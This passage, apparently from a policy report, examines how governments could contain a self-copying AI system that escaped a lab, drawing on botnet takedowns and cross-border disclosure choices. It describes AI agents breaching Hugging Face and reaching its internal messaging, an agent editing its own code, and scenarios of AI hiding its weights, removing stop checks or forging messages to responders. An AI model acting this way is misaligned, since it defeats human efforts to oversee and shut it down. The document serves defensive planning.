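| May 2025 | Bumblebee, Latrodectus, Qakbot, HijackLoader, DanaBot, Trickbot, Warmcookie | About 300 |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | 1,025 |
| June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey | 326 |
| November 2026 | CastleRAT, Gootloader, StealC | 235 |

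The 2024 list comes from the Paris prosecutor's office (Parquet de Paris, 2024). That year's server count comes from Fortune (2024), which also reported four arrests and the seizure of more than 2,000 domain names. Riehle (2025), *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware*, and heise online's *Operation Endgame 3* cover the 2025 rounds.

Police targeted Bumblebee and Trickbot in May 2024 and again a year later, and StealC in June 2026 and again five months later. Enough of each malware family was running to be worth a second operation, though it may not have recovered completely.

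The pace is clearest for StealC. Dutch police have watched continuously for new StealC servers since the June operation, and by 12 November they and their partners had taken down 102, including 80 taken down by the Dutch (Politie's *Internationale actie maakt netwerken van cybercriminelen onschadelijk* (2026)). The total averages about five a week.

StealC is hard to get rid of partly because it is a product. Otto explains that one group writes and maintains such a toolkit and sells or rents it to others, who use it for their own thefts. Seizing a customer's server does not affect the seller, and a new customer can set up another. The Dutch police's steady monitoring suits this problem better than an action week every six months, because a new server may last only days or weeks if the police are always watching.

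In November 2026 the Endgame partners also removed Gootloader from 681 hacked websites that criminals had been using to spread it. The Dutch announcement doesn't say whether the websites' owners agreed first. For most victims, however, the operation provides only information. The seized servers held login details belonging to 6.4 million people, and police passed these to services such as Have I Been Pwned, where anyone can check whether their own are included. A stolen password keeps working after the malware is removed, so its owner still has to change it.

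### When a clean-up is finished

The number of machines that still contact the sinkhole shows how much cleanup remains. Counting IP addresses over several weeks overstates that number, because many internet providers give customers a new address every day or so. During six weeks at the end of 2014, the Conficker sinkholes recorded 12 million addresses, although only about a million machines still had the worm. Asghari and colleagues used hourly averages to avoid counting the same machine repeatedly. An hourly figure misses computers that are switched off, so it understates the total, but it reliably shows whether infections are falling.

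The number of infected machines can also appear to fall when it hasn't. The count for Conficker dropped several times because the sinkholes had broken down. In late 2010 it dropped sharply in China, possibly because many users there had moved to a newer type of internet address that the sinkholes couldn't detect. Before accepting that a country is clean, responders should check that its machines could still have reached the sinkhole.

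Remote removal is also hard to confirm, because a machine goes silent whether the removal works, its owner unplugs it or a firewall blocks it. The number of removal commands sent is a poor measure of success. In the PlugX operation, Sekoia sent nearly eleven for every address, perhaps because several infected computers shared an address or because USB sticks reinfected machines it had just cleaned. The only way to be sure is to examine a sample of the computers, which usually requires help from their owners and the authorities in their country. That inspection can also show whether other malware is present and whether the owner has fixed the weakness that allowed the original infection.

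Responders also need to decide how long a botnet must stay quiet before they stop watching. Six months of monitoring after Emotet's uninstaller ran would have seemed generous, but it would have ended about three weeks before the botnet came back. Asghari and colleagues wanted national programmes to support sinkholes for the long term, and perhaps pay for them, because infections decline so slowly. PlugX shows the risk of abandoning an old address. Sekoia bought it for $7 to study the worm, but anyone else could have bought it and taken over tens of thousands of computers.

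## Adapting the procedure to an AI system that copies itself

Botnet operators have to stay in contact with the machines they hijack. Defenders have used that contact to count the machines, cut them off and, in a few cases, clean them. A spreading AI system doesn't need an operator, because each copy makes its own decisions. Air and colleagues note that once a copy has its weights in place, it runs without outside help. The table compares these tasks and includes arrests because they were part of the Avalanche operation.

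| Task | What still works | What fails | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the machines | Reports from victims and hosting firms | Counting machines at a sinkhole | Lists of suitable hardware |
| Block the names | Cutting off services that copies use | Stopping orders from reaching the machines | Filtering by internet providers and hosting firms |
| Seize the servers | Switching off hardware and closing rented accounts | Disabling the network through a few central servers | Shutdowns by many owners at once |
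| Clean up | Owners wiping their own machines | Sending a removal file through the operator's update system | A stop command that the developer built in |
| Keep watch | Looking for signs of a return | Watching a known list of names | Repeated checks of suitable hardware |
| Arrest the operator | Catching a person who released the system | Stopping copies that nobody directs | None |

### How much hardware a copy needs

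The number of machines that responders have to check depends mostly on the size of the model. The memory needed to hold a model's weights is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. The most successful open-weight model in the Palisade experiment has 27 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 54 gigabytes, which fits on one 80-gigabyte accelerator (a specialised processor for AI) and leaves 26 gigabytes for working data. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs 13 of these accelerators for the weights alone.

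A connection of 1 gigabit per second carries an eighth of a gigabyte each second. The transfer times below are new calculations that assume nothing else is using the connection.

| Model | Size of the weights | 80 GB accelerators | Transfer at 1 gigabit per second | Transfer at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion weights, 2 bytes each | 54 GB | 1 | 7 minutes | 1.2 hours |
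| Palisade's largest, 122 billion weights | 119 GB | 2 | 16 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| 1 trillion weights, 1 byte each | 1,000 GB | 13 | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |

Copying even the largest of these models takes less than a day, so file size alone won't delay a system for long. A laboratory could slow the first escape by limiting how fast data can leave the building. At 10 megabits per second, a terabyte would take more than nine days to send. But the limit has no effect on copies already outside.

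Hardware is a bigger obstacle. Manufacturers often put eight accelerators in a server, so the trillion-weight model would need two servers with a fast link between them. Most such equipment is in the data centres of cloud companies, AI developers, universities and governments. Chip suppliers know whom they sold it to, and cloud companies know who is renting it. A government could probably draw up a useful list of places to look by asking these companies.

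Nobody has such a list for the smaller model. Engineers can also compress a model, usually with some loss of ability. At half a byte per weight, 27 billion weights take up 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on the graphics card of a good gaming computer. The possible hosts would then include computers in private homes, where Conficker lasted for years.

The line between the two cases will move as hardware improves. Six accelerators with 192 gigabytes each could hold the trillion-weight model, and compression could reduce that to three. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments track computing resources, and the list would need regular updates to be useful in an emergency.

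*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes two situations that correspond to the two sizes of model. One is a "self-exfiltration window", a short period when a highly capable system has got out but still depends on hardware that people can identify. The other is a swarm of less capable agents on cloud servers and consumer devices, so numerous that they are hard to eradicate. The more capable system may therefore be easier to find, but only at first.

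Even a complete list of accelerators would miss weaker machines like those in the Toronto experiment, which relied on a model running on other computers. But those machines would become harmless once responders shut down every computer running the model.

### Blocking names and cutting connections

A self-directing copy isn't waiting for orders, so blocking domain names would achieve much less than it did against Conficker.

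*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers an extreme version in which the United States disables the domain name system worldwide. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of that system. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. The American government could therefore do more without foreign help here than with most parts of the internet.

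Shutting down the domain name system would achieve little. Other servers keep temporary copies of its records, so most names would keep working for up to a day. An AI could also store numeric addresses and use them directly. Vermeer calls the system "a solution to a human problem" and doubts that losing it would stop a capable AI.

Cutting the physical connections would be more effective but much harder. Vermeer counts more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and more than 1,000 exchange points, the buildings where networks connect to one another. He thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic. But satellite links, private cables and connections within countries would remain. Copies already running would keep running, and responders would have to coordinate without the internet.

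Narrower blocks are more promising. Some of the Palisade agents downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, which could refuse to supply them. An internet provider could cut the link between a weak machine and the hijacked computer that runs its model. A copy that rents its hardware has to reach and pay the rental company, and either step could be blocked. Each of these blocks could slow the system down, but it could then look for another route.

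### Switching off the machines

Seizing hardware carries over better to an AI system that copies itself. A copy stops when its processor loses power, and the person who turns it off doesn't have to understand the model. Gruetzemacher bases containment on this dependence on hardware and power. He lists what an AI system would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, power, factories and autonomous robots. Containment means taking away enough of these to stop the system from operating freely.

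Dubber and Lazar (2025) stress in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that an armed robot that escapes human control eventually runs out of fuel or ammunition, whereas software can keep copying itself. This is a good reason not to wait for the problem to end on its own. But a large model needs scarce processors and a lot of electricity, which people can cut off.

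The way to switch off a copy depends on how it got its hardware. If it rents a server, the hosting firm can close the account, much as hosting firms disconnected 221 of Avalanche's servers. If it has broken into somebody's machine, the owner can disconnect the machine. Many people whose computers had Conficker had no strong reason to act, but this owner does, because accelerators are expensive and a large model running on them gets in the way of other work.

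Responders would have to reach far more of the network than they did with a botnet. Police could disable Avalanche by seizing its servers and domain names, and leave the infected computers for later. Air and colleagues point out that with a self-copying system, responders have to remove every copy. Any surviving copy can start the spread again, so a country that refuses to cooperate is as serious a gap as a registry that refused to block Conficker's domain names.

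Switching a machine off leaves the weights on its disk, so the software may start the model again if the owner turns the machine back on. The owner should keep the machine off the network, copy the disk for investigators, wipe the original, and fix the weakness that let the system in.

### Removing copies without an update channel

German police removed Emotet through the update system its operators had built, but a self-sufficient AI copy has no such system unless the developer added one.

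A developer could write the agent's software so that it regularly checks for a signed order to stop. But an agent that can edit its own software could remove the check. Several times in the Toronto experiment, the agent changed its own code after failing to break into a machine or copy itself. Guan and colleagues placed every safeguard outside the virtual machines running the agent because they assumed it could alter anything inside them.

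A developer could also train its model to stop when it reads a secret phrase. This response would be part of the weights, so every copy would have it. Responders would still have to get each copy to read the phrase, and further training might remove the response. Anyone who learned the phrase could also use it to stop the developer's legitimate copies. The developer would need to test the mechanism well before an emergency.

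Vermeer considers a more aggressive substitute that he calls hunter/killer AI, a program that would break into affected machines and delete the rogue system. It would have the advantage of running on whole data centres, while the rogue system would have to use whatever processors it could find. But it would need advanced hacking skills and enough independence to fight an adaptable opponent. Vermeer isn't sure that people could give it that independence and still control it.

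A hunter/killer AI would also raise a worse version of the legal problem from the Emotet takedown. The German file performed one simple, predetermined action, whereas a hunter/killer AI would choose its own methods on computers in other countries. It might also come from the government whose laboratory had caused the incident. Few of those countries would accept it if they had not been asked first.

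The machines' owners would therefore have to do most of the removal. Data centres employ people who can reinstall a server in an afternoon, so clean-up there should go much faster than it did for Conficker. If copies could run on home computers, Conficker's slow decline would be a better guide.

Gruetzemacher warns governments not to lift emergency measures before they have removed the system, or the danger will return to its earlier level. He imagines an AI that splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news and reassembles the model when it detects that restrictions are easing. He admits that running a model this way might be impossibly slow, but an intact file on one forgotten server would cause the same problem. His only sure remedy is to keep the restrictions or replace the hardware, and he doubts that governments would do either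 after anything short of a near-existential disaster.

### Nobody to arrest

A person might still have released the system on purpose, which Air and colleagues treat as a separate threat from an AI that starts copying itself on its own initiative. Police who caught that person might learn when the spread began and where the first copies went, but the copies would keep running.

The lack of an operator matters more for how quickly the system can change. Conficker's author took days or weeks to respond to each of the defenders' moves, and he had to deliver his new code to the infected machines. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that malicious software that adapts as it spreads can outrun a manual response. Each AI copy could try something different as soon as its first attempt failed.

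This independence also has a drawback for the system. Copies that never communicate can't warn one another or share what they have learned. If they do communicate, they create traffic that defenders can look for.

### Weeks of organising against hours of copying

| What happened | How long it took |
|---|---|
| The Conficker group organised registries against version C | Under three weeks |
| Shadowserver prepared the blocking of Avalanche's names | 18 months, within an investigation of about four years |
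| Police investigated Emotet and took it over | Years |
| Removals of PlugX began after Sekoia took control of its address | 10 months |
| An AI copied itself onto three further machines in the Palisade experiment | 2 hours 41 minutes |
| The Toronto worm reached half of a 33-machine network | About 5 days |

These times aren't directly comparable, because the researchers had prepared easy targets for the AI systems, while the police were also gathering evidence for trials. Ordinary worms can spread quickly too, as Conficker did on its first night. But defenders had weeks to organise against Conficker because most of the potential damage depended on its author's next order. They wouldn't have that time against an AI system, which could act without waiting for orders.

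Whether three weeks is too long depends on how fast the number of copies grows. If the Toronto worm started on one machine, the number of copies doubled about every 30 hours until the worm reached half the network. The table shows how many copies there would be after three weeks, starting from one, at different growth rates.

| Time to double | Copies after three weeks |
|---|---|
| 30 hours | About 114,000 |
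| 3 days | 128 |
| 1 week | 8 |

For a trillion-weight model, the first figure would mean nearly 1.5 million 80-gigabyte accelerators. The system would run out of machines it could break into long before then, so the figure is not a forecast. At the slowest rate, an effort like the one against Conficker might still arrive in time. Nobody has measured the real rate on the open internet, so planners can't safely assume they would have weeks.

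Some existing methods are fast enough. A hosting firm can act on an abuse notice the same day, and the contact points under the Budapest Convention are open around the clock. The slow parts of botnet takedowns were finding the right official, explaining the request and settling who had the authority to act. Governments can do much of this work before an incident.

### What response planners propose

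Planning for this kind of emergency is at an early stage. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They want governments and developers to agree on a definition and on signs to look for. They also want developers to rehearse how they would escalate an incident and to prepare containment measures they can use quickly. They think firewalls and malware detection are still essential but may not be enough.

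Gruetzemacher offers a more detailed plan, which matches the response to the severity of the incident.

| Class | If the AI actively resists control | If control fails by accident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring and isolation of particular systems | Automatic switches within an organisation |
| 1 | Network and data-centre shutdowns, with international coordination | National emergency shutdowns |
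| 2 | Cutting power and production, despite catastrophic harm | Shutdowns across several countries |

He uses "accident" to mean something like many AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow. He recommends automatic circuit breakers for this, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. An AI that escaped because a laboratory was careless and then resisted shutdown would belong in the other column, where officials have to authorise each step. Copies in data centres in several countries would probably call for a class 1 response.

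Vermeer asked what the United States could do alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He considered shutting down the internet, using AI tools, and exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground. He estimated that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to produce strong effects across the mainland United States, and about 150 to produce them across a tenth of the world's land. Buildings might protect many of the computers, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate.

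Vermeer concludes that none of these options is reliable and that governments need to plan joint action with partners before a crisis. This is the most direct support so far for the premise that an originating state can't reach every copy by itself. The support is limited because he assumed an AI that already threatened humanity worldwide and deliberately left out smaller measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre.

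Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication, sets geopolitics aside in his own paper but says that no single country could manage a major incident "without cooperation or violations of other nations' sovereignty". The possibility of violating sovereignty weakens the argument for early disclosure, because a powerful state might act abroad without asking. Germany did this with Emotet and apparently met no protest. But switching off a foreign data centre by hacking or force would be a far more serious intrusion than sending a file that deletes malware, and the host state could get the centre switched off by phoning its owner.

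Vermeer and Gruetzemacher also disagree about AI tools. Vermeer includes hunter/killer AI among the ways to contain a rogue system. Gruetzemacher would use it only after containment, to remove copies, because it can't immediately cut off the system's power or hardware. He is more optimistic about disrupting networks, since a partial shutdown may be enough to hinder the system, though he expects the system to keep spreading.

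Researchers also disagree about how much responders need to know before they act. Gruetzemacher thinks a response should still work when detection and verification are poor. Exercises at RAND suggest this would be difficult. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which participants advised an American president during an imaginary cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the scenario, investigators traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents spreading worldwide.

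Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for conflict around Taiwan if China had launched the attack, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if an AI had done it. In all four sessions, participants thought international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against a rogue AI, and they wanted a private channel to Beijing in place beforehand. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

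The exercises reveal a danger for an originating state that stays silent. A host state that finds hostile software from a rival's territory may mistake it for a deliberate attack and prepare to retaliate when it should be switching off machines. The exercises can't show what governments would really do, because the scenario was invented and only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former US officials.

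*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes similar sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals misused a model from a company that the government had backed. The officials could not independently assess the model and had to rely on whatever the developer chose to share. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. When a second, open-weight model with similar abilities appeared, the governments lost their leverage over the first company. The scenario involved misuse rather than self-copying, but responders to a spreading system would depend on the developer in the same way.

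Several proposals try to save time by settling procedures in advance. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, suggests that international organisations prepare protocols they can activate without waiting for states to agree. It names a UN office for digital technology as one body that could write them for cross-border AI incidents. China may be open to some of this. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), the 2025 update of a Chinese AI safety framework calls for more consensus on tackling loss of control together. But this is a statement of principle and doesn't commit anyone to respond when contacted.

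### What only the developer would know

Researchers learned how Conficker worked by taking apart copies of it, and they never needed its author's help. Responders could learn a good deal from a captured AI copy in the same way. They could measure the weights, read the agent's software and instructions, and watch how it behaved on an isolated machine. This takes time, and a copy can't reveal everything. If the system came from a laboratory, the developer would probably have information that nobody else could supply quickly:

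- The size and format of the weights, which show what hardware can run them and therefore which owners to contact first.
- A fingerprint of the original file, for recognising copies.
- The time of the escape and the first addresses that the system contacted. Investigators can use these to trace later copies and estimate how many there are.
- The passwords, accounts and money that the system had access to, so that other companies can block them.
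- The results of the developer's own tests, especially how well the system breaks into computers and whether it resists shutdown.
- Any built-in way to stop it, and whether that method has worked in tests.
- Which outside copies are legitimate, so that responders don't shut down a paying customer.
- Evidence that the release was an accident, if it was one.

Host states could begin without most of this, as Hugging Face did. The developer's information matters most for copies that nobody has noticed yet. Without knowing the model's size, a government couldn't tell whether to search a few hundred data centres or millions of ordinary computers.

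The developer's knowledge could also go out of date, because a copy might compress its weights to fit smaller machines, change its software or steal new passwords. Responders abroad would need to report what they found to the developer so that it could revise its advice.

If the model were open-weight, the size and format of its weights would already be public, and the company that trained it might have nothing to add except advice on how the model works.

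## Deciding what to tell each foreign partner

The argument for early disclosure depends on the assumption that host states can't help without information from the originating state. That state could share the missing model's size and the addresses it first contacted, which would help others find copies, but withhold the laboratory's name, which would mostly help them assign blame.

### What each partner needs before it acts

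| Partner | What it needs to know | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | The exact names and dates, its legal basis for blocking them, and how to check that the request is genuine | How the system works and where it came from |
| Hosting or cloud firm | Which accounts or machines to examine, the signs of a copy, and how to isolate one without destroying evidence | The origin, the weights and the developer's methods |
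| National response team | How the system spreads, which networks in its country have copies, how urgent the matter is, and whom it may tell | The origin, at first |
| Government | Who released the system, whether that was an accident, how dangerous it is, and what the sender wants done | Most of the technical detail |

The first row is based on what registries asked for during the Conficker response. The other rows are judgements, but the Hugging Face break-in supports them, because the company closed the flaws and rebuilt its servers without knowing where the attack came from.

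A government has to decide whether another country is attacking it, so it needs to know where the AI system came from. If the originating state hides this, it risks mistaken retaliation, a danger that came up in RAND's exercises.

Partners usually need some information, but those who switch off machines can often act without an admission. The options below are ordered from most to least open.

### A public warning

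A public warning reaches computer owners whom no government could list, which would matter most if copies of the AI system could run on home computers. Just after 1 April 2009, a member of the group fighting the Conficker worm published an "eye chart", a web page of pictures loaded from security companies' sites. The worm blocked those sites, so anyone who saw gaps in the chart probably had an infected computer. Two large South Korean web portals used a version of the chart.

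Publicity also helped criminals. According to The Rendon Group, some sent spam advertising fake Conficker removal kits to collect money or card numbers from frightened users.

Disclosure hurts the originating state politically at once, and whatever the state leaves out attracts attention. OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were behind the breach of Hugging Face's systems, but it held back most of the details while it investigated. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that others in the industry were publicly asking for them by 24 July. Hugging Face's chief executive was more forgiving and said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A government might not get the same goodwill from a rival, but it could at least say that it had come forward.

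### A confidential warning

A confidential warning to every host state can get official help everywhere without alarming the public, but it could leak. If each of 30 governments independently had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 26%. If each had a 5% chance, it would be 79%. These figures only illustrate how quickly the risk grows, and the Avalanche partners did keep their secret until the action day. A leak would be embarrassing, but the governments with the best claim to know would already have been told.

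Telling only a few allies reduces the risk of a leak. With five governments, the same assumptions put it at 5% and 23%. But the allies can search only their own territory, and the originating state can't choose where the copies go. If an excluded country then finds a copy, it learns that others received protection it didn't get. That is likely to do more harm than a leak from a warning sent to everyone, and it would happen just when the originating state needed that country's help.

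Members of the Conficker group faced the same problem. At least three told The Rendon Group, in these or similar words, that "you can't control who gets infected". One concluded that "at some point you have to give information to those you don't trust."

### What the Conficker group learned about trust

The group discussed how large it should be on 11 February 2009, the day before Microsoft publicly announced the group. A small group could guard its data and decide quickly, but it couldn't block domain names in countries where it had no members. The group never fully resolved this tradeoff. One member later said both that it had become too large and that the expansion had been necessary.

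Keeping to a circle of friends also left out people who could help. A researcher who joined more than a month late said that "nobody invited us". On 4 February, SRI published an analysis of the worm that members relied on, but nobody from SRI belonged to the group at the time. A government that warned only its usual partners could likewise miss the people who understood the AI system best.

Some members feared that the worm's author was reading their mailing list. They never confirmed this, but he clearly followed security research, because version B used a cryptographic method that its designers had published barely two months earlier. Splitting into sub-groups let members vet people again and keep sensitive work on smaller lists, but it also left many people, including some of the leaders, unable to follow the whole effort.

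Press coverage caused more open quarrels. On 6 February a news site reported that two companies, OpenDNS and Kaspersky Lab, planned to register Conficker's domain names in advance. Some members accused others of taking credit for everybody's work. The leaders discouraged public comment, and three days later a member persuaded a reporter, for security reasons, not to mention the group. Some people kept talking to journalists, which others took as a breach of trust.

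Members who stayed silent also asked why they couldn't talk to the press when colleagues were briefing governments and paying clients. The group never settled this, but it did agree on which details members could discuss. They spoke fairly freely about versions A and B and were more careful about version C until researchers had published more about it.

A government that warned others about an AI system would face the same complaint if it briefed its own cloud companies while asking the other governments to keep quiet. It should therefore state in the warning who may share it and with whom.

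### Warnings that leave out the origin

A national response team could send out technical signs of infection without saying where the AI system came from. Such teams routinely exchange warnings like this, and a hosting firm needs only these signs to search its machines. But recipients can't easily judge how serious the infection is. An internet provider or hosting firm might ignore an anonymous notice about unusual file transfers, as some may have ignored the warnings about Conficker.

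The signs can also reveal where the model came from, because nobody can describe a secret model precisely without having the original or a captured copy. If the warning arrives before any victim has reported a copy, the recipient will suspect that the sender's country made the model. Exposure should still do relatively little damage, because everything in the warning was true and the originating state can add what it left out without retracting anything.

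A developer can also ask other companies directly to cancel passwords, close accounts and preserve records, and they often do so within a day. But it can't force an unwilling firm to cooperate, and it has no authority over machines it doesn't own. Competitors may also hesitate to share information. Some members of the Conficker Working Group worried that competition law might apply to companies that worked together against a threat.

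A request that starts out narrow may widen. OpenAI asked Hugging Face only about some stolen credentials, but a developer that had hoped to limit the exchange to those would have failed. The publicity was also harsh. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* counted the delay from the weekend of the break-in, although OpenAI had only just learned of its own role. A government that hid what it knew from a foreign partner would look at least as bad.

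A government might go further and present the escape as ordinary cybercrime. That could open the police channels that worked against Avalanche, and hosting firms would act on abuse notices. But it would also mislead responders. A team that expects password-stealing malware searches for a small program and a command server, and may overlook a terabyte of model weights on a machine that contacts no other machine.

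A criminal cover story would probably fail once somebody captured a copy, because investigators would find an AI model with no criminal customer and no operator. If officials had sworn under oath that a criminal was responsible, their court orders could be thrown out, and foreign police would have reason to doubt their next request. Treating the matter as a crime can also deter volunteers. One member of the Conficker Working Group said more private experts would help if they didn't fear being drawn into court disputes over evidence.

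A government that doesn't yet know the cause can honestly ask for help with a suspected intrusion, as Hugging Face did, as long as it corrects that description when it learns more.

### Disabling copies abroad without asking

The least open choice is to break into foreign machines and switch the copies off without telling the host state. This needs no help, but it works only on copies that the originating state can find and access. A machine's owner may notice that it has stopped or been wiped. If the host state then finds American tools next to an American AI system, it could reasonably conclude that both were part of one attack.

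In the United States, such work has usually had a court's permission when companies took part. According to Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers*, a Virginia court authorised a large technology company to disrupt Trickbot in 2020, and Google took down a network used by hackers in January 2026 with a court's approval. The effects don't always last. Trickbot, for example, later helped rebuild Emotet.

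In August 2026 President Trump ordered a broader programme. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) tells the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security to let vetted American companies carry out two kinds of operation against foreign criminal groups. Companies may gather information by entering computers without the owner's permission, intending to remain undetected. They may also disrupt or destroy systems and data.

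The government formally keeps control. Two directors, one from each department, must approve every operation in writing. They can't approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure people, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. The departments may require each company to put up at least $1 million, which it would lose if it broke its contract. WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private Sector Participation* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the memorandum does not appear to let companies hack back on their own.

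US law is a smaller obstacle than foreign law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by law enforcement, and the memorandum describes the programme in nearly the same words. But that exemption doesn't bind a court in the country where the computer is located, which could treat the company's staff as ordinary hackers.

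The published memorandum contains no step for asking the host state's permission or notifying it. It requires the programme to respect America's international obligations and coordinate with the State Department, and part of the procedure is in a classified annex. All its examples of operations that go too far involve American people or systems, rather than innocent foreign ones such as a hospital in Brazil. A company that discovers it has hit an American person or system must stop and report it.

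Critics think that private operations are likely to hit innocent targets. The consultant Pareekh Jain said in eSecurity Planet's *President Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Sector Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* that criminals "hide inside real company networks" and rent ordinary cloud servers with stolen cards. Nick Carr of Microsoft was most worried about attribution. The memorandum makes misattribution more dangerous because it requires officials to assume that a foreign group is not state-run unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits*, published before the memorandum, reported fears that private operations would also disrupt existing investigations.

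These objections are stronger for an escaped AI system, because a copy is likely to be in a legitimate data centre, alongside the owner's work.

Several members of the Conficker Working Group, however, thought that defence alone was no longer enough. Rodney Joffe, who led the group for a time, complained in 2009 that a Canadian law against running programs on a computer without its owner's permission had blocked countermeasures as well as crime. If a host government refused to answer while copies of an AI system multiplied on its territory, acting without its consent might be the only way to reach them.

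The new programme wouldn't provide the authority, though. It targets foreign groups that commit crimes online, so it would cover a system from an American laboratory only if foreign criminals had stolen or released it. It also isn't clear that the programme will have much capacity. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in mid-October the administration was still choosing the programme's leaders, and that payment and protection for companies were unresolved. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, doubts that executives of companies large enough to matter will accept such poorly defined legal risks.

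Companies might use AI agents for these operations, and Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes that the memorandum does not rule this out. The paper recommends first testing such agents on simulated networks and including a way to shut them down. Without these precautions, an operation against one runaway system could release another.

A March 2026 U.S. executive order directs the secretary of state to press foreign governments to act against cybercriminals, according to Mondaq's *White House Announces Cybercrime Executive Order*. That is harder to do with a government that has just discovered an American contractor in its country's networks.

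### If the system can read the messages

A spreading AI system that read the responders' plans could change its behaviour immediately, without sending out new code as Conficker's author did. This is a realistic worry because, according to OpenAI, its agents got into Hugging Face's internal messaging platform during the July break-in while trying to solve a test. An agent trying to stay on those servers could have looked there for the plan to remove it.

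The AI system could also send false messages to partners. When Hugging Face analysed the attack, it had to separate the intruder's real effects from decoy activity. A system with a stolen email account could go further and send a registry a false list of domain names, or tell a hosting firm to disconnect the defenders. Partners could no longer rely on a written request alone, and a familiar voice on the telephone might not be enough either, since AI can imitate one.

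Responders would need contacts and passphrases exchanged in person beforehand, and computers that had never been connected to an affected network. They would also have to call back on a known number before acting. The Avalanche partners spent the action days together at Europol's command post, an arrangement that would suit this problem well. These measures are slower than a mailing list and harder to extend to 100 countries.

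They should also be careful about analysing evidence with a commercial AI model, because the company that runs the model may see the evidence and might even have developed the intruder. Hugging Face kept the attack data and stolen credentials in-house by using a model on its own computers.

Governments can more safely publish signs of the system's presence that it can't easily change. The system can abandon a network address or a stolen password in seconds, but it would find it harder to do without memory, electricity and large file transfers. A public warning could therefore describe the hardware a copy needs, while governments share addresses and file fingerprints only with the people who will use them. The signs that are safest to publish are also the least specific, since many legitimate customers use a lot of memory too.

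Secrecy is worth less if the system has probably learned about the search already. Keeping quiet would still spare the originating state embarrassment, but the search would no longer surprise the system, and owners of affected computers who can be reached only by a public warning would not get one.

### A warning that a cloud firm could use

Suppose a laboratory loses a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. Its government wants a cloud firm abroad to look for copies, but doesn't want to hand over the weights or explain how the developer trained them. The warning could contain:

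- The size of the weights, about 1,000 gigabytes, and the minimum hardware, 13 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each. A compressed copy would need less.
- The time of the escape and the first addresses that the system contacted.
- A set of fingerprints for recognising the file.
- Instructions to disconnect a suspected copy, preserve the disk and telephone a named contact.
- A list of people with whom the firm may share the warning.

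To make the fingerprints, the developer cuts the file into 15,625 blocks of 64 megabytes and runs each one through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short code. With SHA-256, a common hash function, each code takes up 32 bytes, so the whole set takes up half a megabyte. The cloud firm can't reconstruct the weights from the codes.

The firm can begin with its own records, without opening anyone's files. It lists customers who have rented enough accelerators and received about a terabyte of data since the escape, then removes those whose activity it can explain. It asks the remaining customers for permission to calculate the same codes from their stored files, or gets a legal order if its country requires one. At a reading speed of one gigabyte a second, checking a terabyte takes about 17 minutes. Even one matching block would be strong evidence, because two different blocks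 almost never produce the same code.

Encrypting, compressing or retraining the weights defeats this method. Adding even a few bytes at the start of the file can also defeat it, because every block then begins in the wrong place. The developer can reduce that problem by making a separate code for each layer of the model. If the customer's disk is encrypted, the firm has only its own records and the customer's answers.

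The warning reveals the model's size, the approximate date of its escape and that the sender had access to the file. This is far less than a rival would need to build the model. The sender should still decide beforehand what to say about the model's origin, because the firm will probably show the warning to its own government, which will ask whose model it is.

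## What governments did when their own code spread abroad

A government that finds copies of an AI system on its territory will want to know where they came from. Governments have faced similar questions about their own code, though not in the botnet takedowns. In three cases since 2010, code that journalists or other governments traced to a state spread to computers around the world. The United States kept quiet about Stuxnet, a worm that escaped in 2010. It privately warned Microsoft about a stolen hacking tool before hackers used it in the WannaCry attack of May 2017. Russia denied launching NotPetya, which struck in June 2017.

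### Stuxnet: the United States says nothing

Stuxnet was a worm that damaged the fast-spinning centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium at its underground plant in Natanz. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so the worm had to reach them through USB sticks and local networks. It then changed the centrifuges' speed while showing the operators recordings of normal readings.

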